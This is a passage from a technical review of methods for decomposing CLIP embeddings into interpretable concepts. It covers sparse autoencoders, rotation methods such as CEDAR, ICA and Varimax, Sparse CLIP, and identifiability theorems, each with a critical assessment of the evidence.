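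The researcher also sets the number of latents. A larger dictionary can hold more specific directions, so it needs fewer active latents to reach the same error. But *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that as the dictionary grows, sparsity tends to make general concepts split up or merge into more specific ones.

In *feature splitting*, several narrow latents replace a broad one. A small dictionary might have one latent for dogs, while a larger one has latents for terriers, hounds and spaniels and none for dogs in general. Each may be accurate for its own kind of dog, but the best single dog detector in the larger dictionary will miss most dogs.

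In *feature absorption*, the broad latent remains but is inactive for some examples it should cover. Suppose the dog direction is (1, 0) and the spots and build particular to dalmatians add (0, 1), so a dalmatian has the embedding (1, 1). Two latents with these directions describe it correctly, with amounts that sum to 2. A single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) also describes it correctly, with an amount of 1.41. Training for sparsity favours the single latent, whether it penalises the number of active latents or the sum of their amounts. The "dog" latent is then active for every dog except dalmatians. The images that activate it most strongly all show dogs, so a person looking through them would not notice the exception.

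The "puppy" atom caused the same problem in SpLiCE, but only because "puppy" happened to be on its word list. An autoencoder can learn a direction that causes this problem during training.

*Matryoshka* autoencoders are one remedy for absorption. They train several nested dictionaries at once, for example the first 100 latents, the first 1,000 and the full set. Each dictionary must reconstruct the embedding using only its own latents, and the loss is the sum of their reconstruction errors. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for dalmatians, the dog latent has to be active for dalmatians too. The later latents then only need to add the detail it leaves out. This weakens the incentive for absorption, but it doesn't guarantee that a person would recognise the latents in the smallest dictionary.

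### Reconstruction against sparsity

Three numbers measure how closely an autoencoder's output matches the original embedding. The first is the cosine similarity between the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues define the second, *R²*, as one minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared distance of the embeddings from their mean, so a network that returned the mean embedding for every image would score 0. The third, the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), is one minus R². For centred embeddings and a well-fitted output, FVU is close to one minus the squared cosine, so a cosine of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained.

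Studies report sparsity as either the number of active latents per embedding (L0) or the percentage of latents that are active or inactive. When the dictionary is large, even a small percentage of active latents can be a large number.

Papadimitriou and colleagues compared five ways of learning a dictionary on CLIP, its relatives SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next piece of its input. They used 600,000 embeddings from MSCOCO for each model. Four methods were autoencoders that used the ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK rules respectively. The fifth was *semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation*, an older technique that splits a table of embeddings into directions and non-negative amounts.

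At equal sparsity, every autoencoder rebuilt the embeddings better than the factorisation did. JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK gave the best balance, and BatchTopK was slightly ahead. TopK and BatchTopK were also easier to train, so the rest of the study uses BatchTopK.

Activation is spread very unevenly across the latents in such a dictionary. In autoencoders with 4,096 latents trained on SigLIP 2, the 512 latents with the highest average activation accounted for about 99% of all activation. Common latents represented concepts such as "red" or "two women", and some of the rare ones were coherent too, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. A low average reconstruction error is therefore substantial evidence about the common latents but almost no evidence about the rare ones, since an autoencoder could lose its yak latent with hardly any change in the average.

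Most latents respond only to images or only to text, a pattern researchers call a split dictionary. Kaushik (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, changes the training to counter it.

The most accurate reconstructions of CLIP embeddings use much longer codes. The Matryoshka autoencoder in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reached a cosine of 0.99, with less than 10% of the variance unexplained, at 80% sparsity, meaning that one latent in five is active. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) trained an autoencoder of the same type with 6,144 latents on CLIP embeddings with 768 coordinates. At 80% sparsity, a dictionary of that size would have about 1,230 active latents for each image, which is more than the number of coordinates in the embedding and too many to read as a list of concepts.

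Cutting the code to a readable length makes the reconstruction less accurate. When Kubaty and colleagues set weak activations of their Matryoshka autoencoder to zero until about 8 latents per image remained, the cosine similarity fell to 0.87. The near-perfect reconstruction and the short list of concepts come from different settings of the method, so a result measured at one setting may not hold at the other.

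*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* extracts a little over 120 semantic concepts from the latents and uses them to search for similar images and to look for bias in tasks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. That would be about 2% of a dictionary with 6,144 latents. The other latents may follow regularities that have no name. Still, the high cosine similarity measures how well all the latents together reconstruct the embeddings, while the evidence that latents are meaningful covers only a small part of them.

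*Through the LENS* (2026) raises a more basic objection to every dictionary that uses the same directions for all images. It argues that such directions can leave several concepts combined in one component, and that they miss structure that is simple only within a small region of the space.

### A rotation instead of a larger dictionary

Kubaty and colleagues propose that much of the entanglement comes from misaligned axes rather than too few dimensions. Their method, CEDAR (Conceptual Embedding Disentanglement via Adaptive Rotation), searches for better axes without changing the number of dimensions. Two older statistical methods, independent component analysis and Varimax, also search for such axes.

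CEDAR subtracts the mean embedding b and multiplies the result by a matrix U. It keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, sets the others to zero and transforms the result back. Training looks for the U that minimises the average reconstruction error:

$$\min_U\ \mathbb{E}_z\left\|\,z-\left(U^{-1}\,\Pi_k\big(U(z-b)\big)+b\right)\right\|_1$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. The method builds U as the matrix exponential of A − Aᵀ, where A is any square matrix, so U always preserves lengths and angles. Training therefore cannot shrink the unwanted coordinates or stretch the wanted ones, and can lower the error only by rotating the axes until a few of them account for most of each embedding.

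Training starts with k = 768, which keeps all the coordinates and makes the copy exact, and gradually lowers k to 10. Each later step uses a random k between 1 and 19, so that the axes don't depend on one particular value.

Kubaty and colleagues compared CEDAR with four autoencoders, each with 6,144 latents. They trained all five methods on the ImageNet training images and removed weak activations until every method left the same share of the variance unexplained. The last column shows the cross-entropy of a classifier trained on the original embeddings and tested on the rebuilt ones, where lower is better.

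| Method | Active units at 25% unexplained | At 30% | At 35% | Cross-entropy at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 27.3 | 13.7 | 6.8 | 2.46 |
| Matryoshka | 8.1 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 2.06 |
| TopK | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.07 |
| BatchTopK | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.95 |
| CEDAR | 11.5 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.09 |

CEDAR performs nearly as well as most of the autoencoders with an eighth as many units, but BatchTopK is better in every column. If anything, the comparison favors CEDAR, because it was trained with 1 to 19 active coordinates, while the TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders were trained with 64 and 32 active latents and then tested with fewer than 8.

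Counts of active units are not quite comparable between dictionaries of different sizes, because identifying 5 units out of 6,144 takes more information than identifying 5 out of 768. Kubaty and colleagues therefore also report the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the active units. At 30% unexplained variance, this logarithm was 30 for CEDAR, 21 for BatchTopK and between 35 and 95 for the others. CEDAR comes second on this measure at the two higher error levels.

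The CEDAR paper concludes that a suitable change of axes can resolve the apparent entanglement and that larger dictionaries are unnecessary, but its results support a weaker claim. CEDAR needs 1.7 times as many active units as BatchTopK at 35% unexplained variance, 2.1 times as many at 30%, and 2.7 times as many at 25%. The larger dictionary's advantage grows when the reconstruction has to include more detail, as one would expect if many rarer concepts shared the same dimensions. All three error levels are high, so the test mostly concerns the few strongest concepts in each image.

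CEDAR reconstructs an embedding exactly when it keeps all 768 coordinates, but so does any rotation, so this is not evidence that the axes are meaningful. Better evidence comes from the images that activate an axis and from a small user study in which participants preferred CEDAR's lists of concepts to those of a Matryoshka autoencoder. Kubaty and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that the axes must be at right angles, so concepts whose directions overlap, such as "dog" and "husky", cannot each have an axis that matches them exactly.

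### Sparsity during contrastive training

An autoencoder or a rotation works on a finished model. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a new model whose embeddings are sparse from the start. It changes ordinary CLIP by adding a ReLU after the last layer, which sets negative coordinates to zero, and by making that layer 72 times as wide, so that an embedding has 55,296 coordinates instead of 768. The model is still trained with the contrastive loss, without a decoder or a reconstruction objective.

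Requiring embeddings to be non-negative encourages sparsity, even though this recipe does not directly penalise active coordinates. When no coordinate can be negative, no term of a dot product can be negative, so two embeddings are at right angles only if no coordinate is active in both. Training pushes the embeddings of mismatched images and captions apart, which favours sharing as few active coordinates as possible. Qin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that contrastive learning with non-negative embeddings is equivalent to a non-negative matrix factorisation.

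The ReLU also prevents the embeddings from being rotated freely, because a rotation would make some coordinates negative. The axes of this space are therefore not arbitrary, unlike those of ordinary CLIP, so a coordinate can represent one concept, although it is not guaranteed to.

In trials with a small model and 15 million image–text pairs, both the ReLU and the extra width were necessary. The ReLU alone lowered accuracy, and extra width alone did not raise accuracy or produce any zeros. An L1 penalty and a TopK rule with 512 active coordinates both gave much lower accuracy than the ReLU. They make the embeddings very sparse from the start, whereas with a ReLU the sparsity develops gradually.

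The temperature of the loss controls the sparsity. It sets the factor that multiplies the cosines, and the original CLIP caps this factor at 100. Lowering the cap leaves fewer coordinates active, but accuracy dropped substantially at a cap of 20. Qin and colleagues have no complete explanation for why the temperature affects sparsity.

They then trained two large models on 2.2 billion pairs, with ceilings of 50 and 40, and compared them with an ordinary dense model. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher is better.

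| Test | Dense model | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification, average of six sets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Fine-grained classes, average of six sets | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Objects inside marked boxes | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

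Sparsity does little harm to classification accuracy. By comparison, rebuilding the inner activations of a smaller CLIP model with Prisma, a published autoencoder, lowered average accuracy on the first six sets from 57.5% to 56.6%. However, the wider last layer in Qin and colleagues' model adds 14% more parameters to the image encoder, and they leave open whether the gains come from the added parameters or from the sparsity.

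The sparse models' weaker performance at matching images with captions matters more for whether their components track individual concepts. Qin and colleagues suspect that these models focus on the main subject of a picture, while MSCOCO captions usually mention several subjects. If so, the coordinate for "dog" may respond well to portraits of dogs but miss a dog in the background of a street scene.

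Even at 0.47% activity, the sparser model had an average of 344 active coordinates per image on the ImageNet training images, more than ten times the length of the lists that Bhalla and colleagues recommend for SpLiCE. The results concern only these new models, and Qin and colleagues caution that insights from them don't transfer directly to existing CLIP models.

Copies of the model saved at several stages of training show how single coordinates changed. After 1% of the training, many already responded to related images and words, but some changed subject completely. Coordinate 40397 went from goatees to the actor Ryan Gosling and then to the footballer David Beckham. Coordinate 10884 went from eye makeup to conjunctivitis. A name that fits a coordinate at one point in training could therefore stop fitting if training continued.

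### Decomposing the encoder instead of its output

While the methods so far split up the finished embedding, others examine the parts of the encoder that produce it. CLIP's image encoder builds the embedding by adding up the outputs of its layers. These include the outputs of many *attention heads*, which pass information between regions of the image. TextSpan runs a large set of images through the model and matches each head's output to text. Some heads turned out to specialise in colours, numbers or places.

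*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) finds components in a model's weights without using images. Its method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), applies *singular value decomposition* to the weight matrix that determines what a head can pass on. This splits the matrix into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, and gives each pair a strength. The last four layers of a large CLIP model have 16 heads per layer and 64 pairs per head, for a total of 4,096 pairs.

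The method uses no images, so no image collection can bias the result. The directions describe what a head can contribute, but how strongly a contribution appears in an image's embedding also depends on the image.

### How a component gets its name

Learned directions have no labels, and researchers assign them in several ways. CEDAR labels each axis with the word from a list whose text embedding is nearest. The nearest word may still be a poor match, because of the modality gap or because the list lacks the right word. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a direction that represents "a red apple". If the list has only "red" and "apple", the direction gets one of these labels, which omits part of its meaning.

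They therefore describe each direction by a mixture of several words with positive weights. Their procedure adds one word at a time and scores each candidate by how well it matches the part of the direction not yet explained, plus a bonus for similarity to the words already chosen. They describe one direction as "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and "winter buds". The bonus makes descriptions easier to read, but it could also hide a real mixture of concepts. If a direction stood for both winter and bicycles, a strong enough bonus would fill the description with winter words and omit bicycles.

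CEDAR keeps a coordinate when its absolute value is large, so an axis can be active in the negative direction, even though its nearest word describes only the positive end. The negative end need not mean the opposite of that word, as the antonyms in the SpLiCE tests showed.

Components can also be named from the images that activate them most, which can correct a name taken from text. The nearest word to CEDAR's axis 347 is "lure", but its strongest images include close-ups of caught fish and anglers with their equipment. "Fishing" would describe them better, and a test that counted only images with a visible lure as correct would score the axis too low. Relying on the strongest images can just as easily make an axis look better than it is, because they don't reveal the gaps that absorption leaves.

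A component that responds to both text and images can be named after the words that activate it most strongly. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words and 80,000 images through their sparse model and listed the top words and images for every coordinate. The two lists agreed for most coordinates, as when the top images showed dogs and the top words included "dog". They agreed less closely for a coordinate that Qin and colleagues call "British", where the top images show currency, buildings and food, and the top words are mostly names of cities. Another coordinate responds to dog roses and to rose hips, the red fruits of the plant. Either list alone would have led to a narrower name. This method cannot be used to name the many autoencoder latents that respond only to images.

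Researchers can also give a language model the images that activate a component most strongly, or their captions, and ask it to summarise what they have in common. This works for thousands of components and can produce phrases that no word list contains. But the summary is limited by the images it is based on, and may describe something they share only by accident. Suppose a component responds to buses and apples, and the ten images that activate it most strongly happen to show red ones. The language model might name the component "red objects", which fits all ten images but is wrong, because the component would also be active for a green apple and would not be active for a red dress. The name therefore has to predict the component's activity on images that were not used to choose it.

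## Theory: when a decomposition can recover the underlying concepts

A component's name can be accurate only if its direction matches an underlying concept. Every decomposition method returns directions, even when the data contain no concepts, so the output alone doesn't show that the directions mean anything. An *identifiability* result is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a procedure recovers the true underlying factors, apart from harmless ambiguities such as their order and sign. Several such results now exist for CLIP-like models. Theorems on linear factorization concern whether concepts such as "red" and "cube" combine by addition, not whether the data reveal their directions.

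### The rotation problem

As in the toy space, rotating the image and text embeddings together leaves every dot product unchanged, so it doesn't change the contrastive loss. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 independent angles, and the loss determines none of them. Identifying the axes therefore requires something else, such as labels, a constraint like the ReLU in Sparse CLIP, or the distribution of the embeddings.

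*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose the true factors z are independent of one another and have a smooth density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. A model that generates images from z can be adjusted to generate them from f(z) without changing the distribution of images, so no number of unlabelled images can show which set of factors is the true one.

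The proof builds such a function by stretching each factor until its distribution is Gaussian, rotating the result, and undoing the stretching. The joint distribution of independent Gaussian values with equal spread is the same in every direction, so the rotation leaves it unchanged, but each entry now mixes all the factors.

Daunhawer and colleagues trace the problem to a 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen, who showed that one cannot in general recover factors from a nonlinear mixture of them. Later work gets around this by using extra information, either an additional variable observed with each example or two views of the same scene. CLIP's training data provide two views, because each image comes with a caption. Another way around the result is to assume that the mixture is linear and the factors are not Gaussian.

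### How non-Gaussian data break the tie

*Kurtosis* measures how far a distribution is from Gaussian. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so researchers often subtract 3 and report the *excess kurtosis*. The excess is high when most values lie close to the mean and a few lie far away, as with a concept that is absent from most images.

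Take two independent concepts, each present in 10% of images, with directions at right angles. A concept that is present with probability p has an excess kurtosis of

$$\kappa=\frac{1-6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)}=\frac{1-0.54}{0.09}\approx 5.1$$

An axis at an angle θ to one of the concepts mixes the two, and its excess kurtosis is κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

| Angle of the axes | Two rare concepts | Two Gaussian factors |
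|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.1 | 0 |
| 15° | 4.5 | 0 |
| 30° | 3.2 | 0 |
| 45° | 2.6 | 0 |

Sums of independent quantities are closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so the excess is highest on the concepts' own axes. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) therefore looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. For Gaussian factors the last column is flat, so no rotation is better than any other. This is why ICA requires independent factors of which at most one is Gaussian.

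### Shared factors as a block

Daunhawer and colleagues study what can be recovered from image–caption pairs when the underlying causes may be mixed nonlinearly. They divide the causes of a pair into content, which the image and text share exactly; style, which may differ between them; and factors that affect only one of them. They assume that smooth, invertible functions turn these causes into the image and the text, that all the causes are continuous, and that each style factor has some chance of differing within a pair. The encoders must output exactly as many numbers as there are content factors and minimise an idealised loss defined for unlimited data.

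Under these assumptions the embedding equals h(c), where c is the list of content factors and h is some invertible function. The embedding doesn't depend on style or on factors specific to one modality, but the theorem places no further restriction on h. With two content factors, c₁ and c₂, an embedding with the entries c₁ + c₂³ and c₂ still counts as a successful recovery. No rotation can remove the c₂³ term, so this result is too weak to justify a search for better axes.

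In simulations, a nonlinear regression recovered the content from the embeddings with an R² between 0.95 and 1.00. For factors specific to one modality, R² was 0. R² for style was also 0 when all the factors were independent, but it was 0.56 when factors of the same kind depended on one another, and up to 0.89 when content influenced style.

Daunhawer and colleagues then rendered scenes with a single coloured object and paired them with generated captions. The object's shape and position were content, and its colour was style because the captions named the colour only approximately. The embeddings captured shape and position once they had three or four dimensions. Larger embeddings also captured the object's colour, but mostly omitted its rotation and the colour of the background.

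CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and nobody knows how many content factors its training data contain. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning without a limit on capacity can encode any shared factor. They compute their scores with regressions that use all the entries of an embedding at once, so the scores, like those from a linear probe, measure what the embedding contains rather than what any one entry represents.

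### Recovery up to a rotation

Stronger assumptions give a stronger result. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond DAGs*, give the image and the text separate but linked lists of factors, z_x and z_t. They leave the direction of the link open, since some captions describe existing images while some images illustrate existing text. In their main model the image factors are uniformly distributed on a sphere, and the text factors are most likely to lie close to them:

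$$p(z_x)=\text{constant},\qquad p(z_t\mid z_x)\propto e^{\,k\,z_t\cdot z_x}$$

The functions that turn the factors into images and texts must again be invertible and differentiable.

The proof relies on the similarity between this formula and the contrastive loss, which also contains exponentials of dot products. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If h is the function from factors to embeddings, this requires

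$$k\,z_x\cdot z_t=\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,h(z_x)\cdot h(z_t)$$

for all pairs. So h preserves dot products up to a fixed scale, and only rotations and reflections do that. The embedding is then Az_x + c, where A is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation that may include a reflection, and c is a constant. Unlike the block result, this one rules out nonlinear distortion, but it leaves the rotation problem exactly as it was.

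Liu and colleagues prove a second result for factors that are distributed uniformly in a box instead of on a sphere. If similarity depends on a distance such as the sum of absolute differences, training recovers each factor separately, up to order, sign and scale. Such a distance changes when the axes rotate, so the loss depends on the choice of axes. But CLIP scales its embeddings to length one and compares them by cosine, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

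Liu and colleagues apply FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, to resolve the remaining rotation in CLIP. For the box model, they first apply *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. They argue that a small region of the sphere is nearly flat and can resemble part of a box.

They tested the theorems on artificial data with ten shared factors. When the sphere assumptions held, a linear regression between factors and embeddings reached an R² of 99.5%. With other distributions and spaces, R² ranged from 88.5% to 99.4%. This is good evidence that contrastive training recovers factors up to a linear map in such settings, but R² would be the same if the embedding were rotated, so these figures don't test ICA. For the box result, Liu and colleagues matched each factor with a single coordinate and found average correlations of at least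 95.6%.

Their first test on CLIP used the portraits in CelebA. They applied FastICA to the embeddings, trained a decoder to turn the components back into faces, and varied one component at a time. They report 16 distinct attributes, compared with 8 and 15 for two methods designed for disentanglement, but say they don't mean this as a ranking. The pictures show that some components have recognisable effects. We can't tell from the count how many other components changed nothing recognisable or changed several things at once. Varying randomly rotated axes in the same way would show how much of the effect is due to ICA.

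The second test trained linear classifiers on ImageNet with two labelled images per class. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Image encoder | CLIP embedding | After FastICA | After PCA and FastICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.0 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 37.6 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 39.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 46.6 |

The gains are consistent, and for ViT-B/16 the average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet also rose, from 32.5 to 37.1% with PCA and FastICA. Liu and colleagues take this as support for their theory. FastICA first *whitens* the data, giving every direction the same variance, and then rotates it. The rotation is the step that matters to the theory, but it can't have caused the gains. Training penalises the sum of the classifiers' squared weights, and if the weights rotate along with the data, neither the predictions nor the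 penalty changes. The best classifier therefore performs equally well under any rotation, so the improvement must come from the whitening or from the smaller number of dimensions, which was 300 for FastICA alone and 160 after PCA.

In *Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning*, a follow-up to *Beyond DAGs* with several of the same authors, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result. They classify an image partly by its similarity to labelled examples after applying FastICA. Without further training, their method scored slightly lower on average over 11 datasets than Tip-Adapter, a similar method that uses the original embeddings. They suspect that ICA disturbs the similarities between images of the same class. Undoing the orthogonal matrix in the theorem would preserve these similarities, so if they are right, FastICA must also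 have changed the embeddings in some other way.

After fine-tuning, their method outperformed Tip-Adapter on all 11 datasets. Removing ICA from the fine-tuned method lowered average accuracy from 66.0% to 64.9% with one example per class, and from 77.6% to 76.0% with 16. This drop is better evidence for the ICA axes, because the fine-tuning uses an L1 penalty, which depends on the rotation, and the main experiments kept all 1,024 dimensions. Whitening could still account for some or all of the drop.

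### Two assumptions that conflict

A more basic problem with the argument for applying ICA to CLIP is that the theorem assumes the factors are uniform on a sphere, a distribution that stays the same after any rotation. So z_x and Az_x have identical distributions, and no procedure that uses only the embeddings can find A. ICA needs independent, non-Gaussian factors. Under the theorem's assumption, the coordinates are not independent, because their squares must add up to one. In 512 dimensions, a coordinate in any direction is also nearly Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of about −0.01.

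Liu and colleagues do not resolve this conflict. They note that a sphere in M dimensions allows at most M − 1 independent factors, but this limit doesn't make the factors distinguishable. They concede that their assumptions may not strictly hold for real data and that nobody can check them directly, since the true factors are unknown. They mainly reply that gains on practical tasks make it reasonable to infer that the assumptions hold closely enough. The classifier results cannot support that inference if they are the same for every rotation.

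If we replaced the uniform distribution with the assumption that the real factors are independent and non-Gaussian, ICA would have independent components to find, but the proof that A is orthogonal would no longer apply. Some of the simulations suggest that linear recovery might still work. When the factors were uniform in a box or followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, R² ranged from 88.5 to 99.1%. However, the encoders in those runs could output vectors of any length, unlike CLIP's.

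Liang and colleagues found that real image embeddings lie in a narrow cone, which is also evidence against the uniform distribution. Jiang and colleagues assert that the factors behind images are often highly non-Gaussian, but they don't test this.

### A test for preferred directions

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that CLIP embeddings have no preferred directions, meaning that they look the same from every angle.

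Zhao and colleagues place the embeddings in a matrix with one row per image, rescale its rows and columns, and factor it as UDVᵀ by singular value decomposition. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the embedding space, D holds their strengths, and each row of U gives the position of one image along those directions. The test uses U because every direction in it has the same overall size, whereas in the raw embeddings a cloud that was just longer in one direction would look like structure. They also drop the first column of U, which mostly reflects the average embedding.

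Next they rotate each row of U by its own random rotation, which keeps the row's length but destroys any direction that the images have in common. They repeat this many times to see which values a statistic takes when there are no preferred directions. The p-value is the share of these randomized versions whose statistic is at least as extreme as that of the real data.

The first of their two statistics is the average absolute excess kurtosis of the columns. It can miss structure that lies between the current axes, so the second one searches over rotations. For a rotation R, the *Varimax objective* is the variance of the squared entries in each column of UR, added up over the columns:

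$$v(R)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\operatorname{Var}_i\big(m_{i\ell}^{2}\big),\qquad M=UR$$

Here k is the number of directions, m_iℓ is the entry of M for image i and direction ℓ, and each variance is taken over the images. The statistic is the largest value of the objective over all rotations. For example, suppose two images lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared entries in each column are 1 and 0, which have a variance of 0.25, so the objective is 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, all the squared entries are 0.5 and the objective is zero. The objective is therefore high for axes on which each image has a few large entries and many small ones.

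For the ImageNet validation images, both statistics lay far outside the range of the random versions, though Zhao and colleagues show this in a figure and give no p-value. They also ran two controls:

| Control | p-value, kurtosis | p-value, Varimax |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors in place of embeddings | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| CLIP embeddings of white-noise images | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The second control is more informative because it shows that the preferred directions don't appear for every kind of image CLIP processes. But the p-values for the meaningless images rose with the number of directions in the test, so the result depends partly on that number.

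The test gives good evidence that CLIP embeddings of photographs are not rotation-invariant, so a method that searches for axes has preferred directions to find. But rotation invariance is easy to violate. Zhao and colleagues' example of a distribution with preferred directions is a mixture of two Gaussian clusters, and any grouping of the images can have a similar effect. If half the photographs in a collection had a watermark or came from one camera, that difference could produce a preferred direction. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't account for structured noise. The test also gives a single result for the whole set of embeddings and doesn't show which directions, if any, match concepts.

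### Varimax and its guarantee

Zhao and colleagues find the individual directions by factoring the rescaled matrix in the same way, keeping k directions, and choosing the rotation R that maximises the Varimax objective for UD. The component amounts are Z = UDR, and the component directions are the columns of Y = VR. For each component, they list the images with the largest amounts and the text descriptions whose embeddings project most strongly onto its direction. They also use the components to remove misleading background cues.

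They compare two rotated components with their unrotated counterparts. The first, selected by hand, shows butterflies feeding on flowers. The second, drawn at random from 50, shows screws, but its descriptions also mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set, so its theme may be long, thin objects rather than screws. One unrotated counterpart combines furniture with animals, and the other combines screws with knitwear. The rotation seems to help, but these are only two examples.

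Zhao and colleagues report that their method reconstructs embeddings better than SpLiCE does with a comparable number of concepts. As with CEDAR's exact reconstructions, this is no evidence for the choice of axes, because the rotation cancels:

$$ZY^\top=UDR(VR)^\top=UDV^\top$$

The evidence for the axes has to come from the identification theorem. Zhao and colleagues assume that the amounts Z satisfy three conditions:

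1. The images are independent draws from one distribution.
2. Within an image, the amounts of the k concepts are independent of one another.
3. The amount of each concept has a kurtosis above 3.

The rotation that maximises the expected Varimax objective then recovers the true axes, up to their order and sign. As in the table of angles, this is because mixing independent amounts lowers their fourth powers. Earlier work on Varimax also required all concepts to have the same variance, and Zhao and colleagues remove that condition.

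The third condition excludes any present-or-absent concept that occurs in between about 21% and 79% of images, because its kurtosis is not above 3. Suppose two independent and equally strong concepts, such as "outdoors" and "daylight", were each present in half the images. After centring, every image would lie at a corner of a square, at (±0.5, ±0.5). All the squared entries would equal 0.25, so the objective would be zero on the concepts' own axes. It would be highest after a 45-degree rotation, so varimax would reliably return axes that each mix the two concepts.

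### The error bound for fixed vocabularies

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of methods that use a fixed list of words. Let the columns of C* be the true concept directions, and let the embeddings be A = Z*C*ᵀ. Let δ be the smallest distance between C* and any matrix that linear combinations of the word directions can form. Then for any choice of amounts Z,

$$\|A-ZC_W^\top\|_F\ \ge\ \sigma_k(Z^*)\,\delta$$

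where the columns of C_W are the word directions and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The factor σ_k(Z*) is the smallest singular value of the true amounts, and it is large only if all k concepts vary substantially and separately across the images.

For instance, suppose the only true concept has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), while the word directions cover only the first two dimensions. The word directions cannot represent the third entry, so δ is 0.8. If each of 100 images contains the concept in amount 1, σ is 10 and the total error is at least 8, or 0.8 per image.

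Zhao and colleagues use the bound to explain SpLiCE's reconstruction error, but it is probably vacuous in this case. SpLiCE has 15,000 word directions in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so they almost certainly span the whole space, and linear combinations of them can form any concept direction exactly. In that case δ is zero, and so is the lower bound on the error. SpLiCE's actual errors arise because it allows only a few words per image and no negative weights, and the theorem includes neither restriction.

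### Concepts that occur together

The independence condition is the hardest to defend for photographs. It requires, for example, that images of beaches be no more likely than other images to show swimwear. Suppose these two concepts have perpendicular directions and each occurs in 10% of images. If they were independent, 1% of images would contain both, but suppose 8% do. The table gives the Varimax objective when each concept's amount is 0 or 1 and its average has been subtracted.

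| Images with both concepts | On the concepts' own axes | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.115 | 0.074 |
| 8% | 0.115 | 0.198 |

In the second case, the maximum is at 45 degrees. One of the rotated axes measures beach and swimwear together. The other is positive for an empty beach and negative for swimwear beside a pool, and its excess kurtosis is 22, more than four times that of either concept. ICA returns the same two mixtures. Its components are always uncorrelated, so it can't return two concepts with a correlation of 0.78. Varimax also fails when the dependence is weaker, because the best axes switch to the mixtures once about 32% of beach images also contain swimwear.

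Both mixed axes reflect a real regularity in the images, as does a component that blends dogs with leashes. A statistical objective can therefore favor a direction that doesn't match any concept a person would name. More data wouldn't help, because the objective peaks at the wrong angle even with unlimited images.

Zhao and colleagues' own components seem to violate the condition. They include one for a single dog and another for a group of dogs. An image that shows only one dog can't also show a group, so the amounts of the two components are not independent, and the concept "dog" is split between them.

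The Varimax theorem and Liu and colleagues' result for the sphere also apply only when there are no more concepts than embedding dimensions, so neither covers sparse autoencoders with thousands of latents. In the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, no two of the five concept directions are perpendicular. ICA and Varimax would return two perpendicular axes, so at most one axis could match a concept exactly, even if all five concepts were rare and independent.

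## Controlled image sets: whether concepts add up and stay independent

Nobody knows the true factors behind ordinary photographs, and related concepts such as beaches and swimwear tend to occur together. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing a few factors, such as colour, shape and size, and producing an image for every combination of their values. The dSprites dataset contains 2D figures that vary in shape, size, orientation, colour and position. MPI3D shows objects on a robot arm, and PUG-Animal shows computer-rendered animals.

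Controlled image sets allow two tests of the assumption that concepts are directions that add. The first is whether embeddings show *linear factorization*, meaning that each embedding equals a sum of one vector per factor value, such as "red" plus "cube". SpLiCE's check with pasted pictures was a rough version of this test for whole images. The second is whether the vectors for different factors are at right angles, so that changing the colour leaves the shape's part of the embedding unchanged.

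### Estimating a factor's vector by averaging

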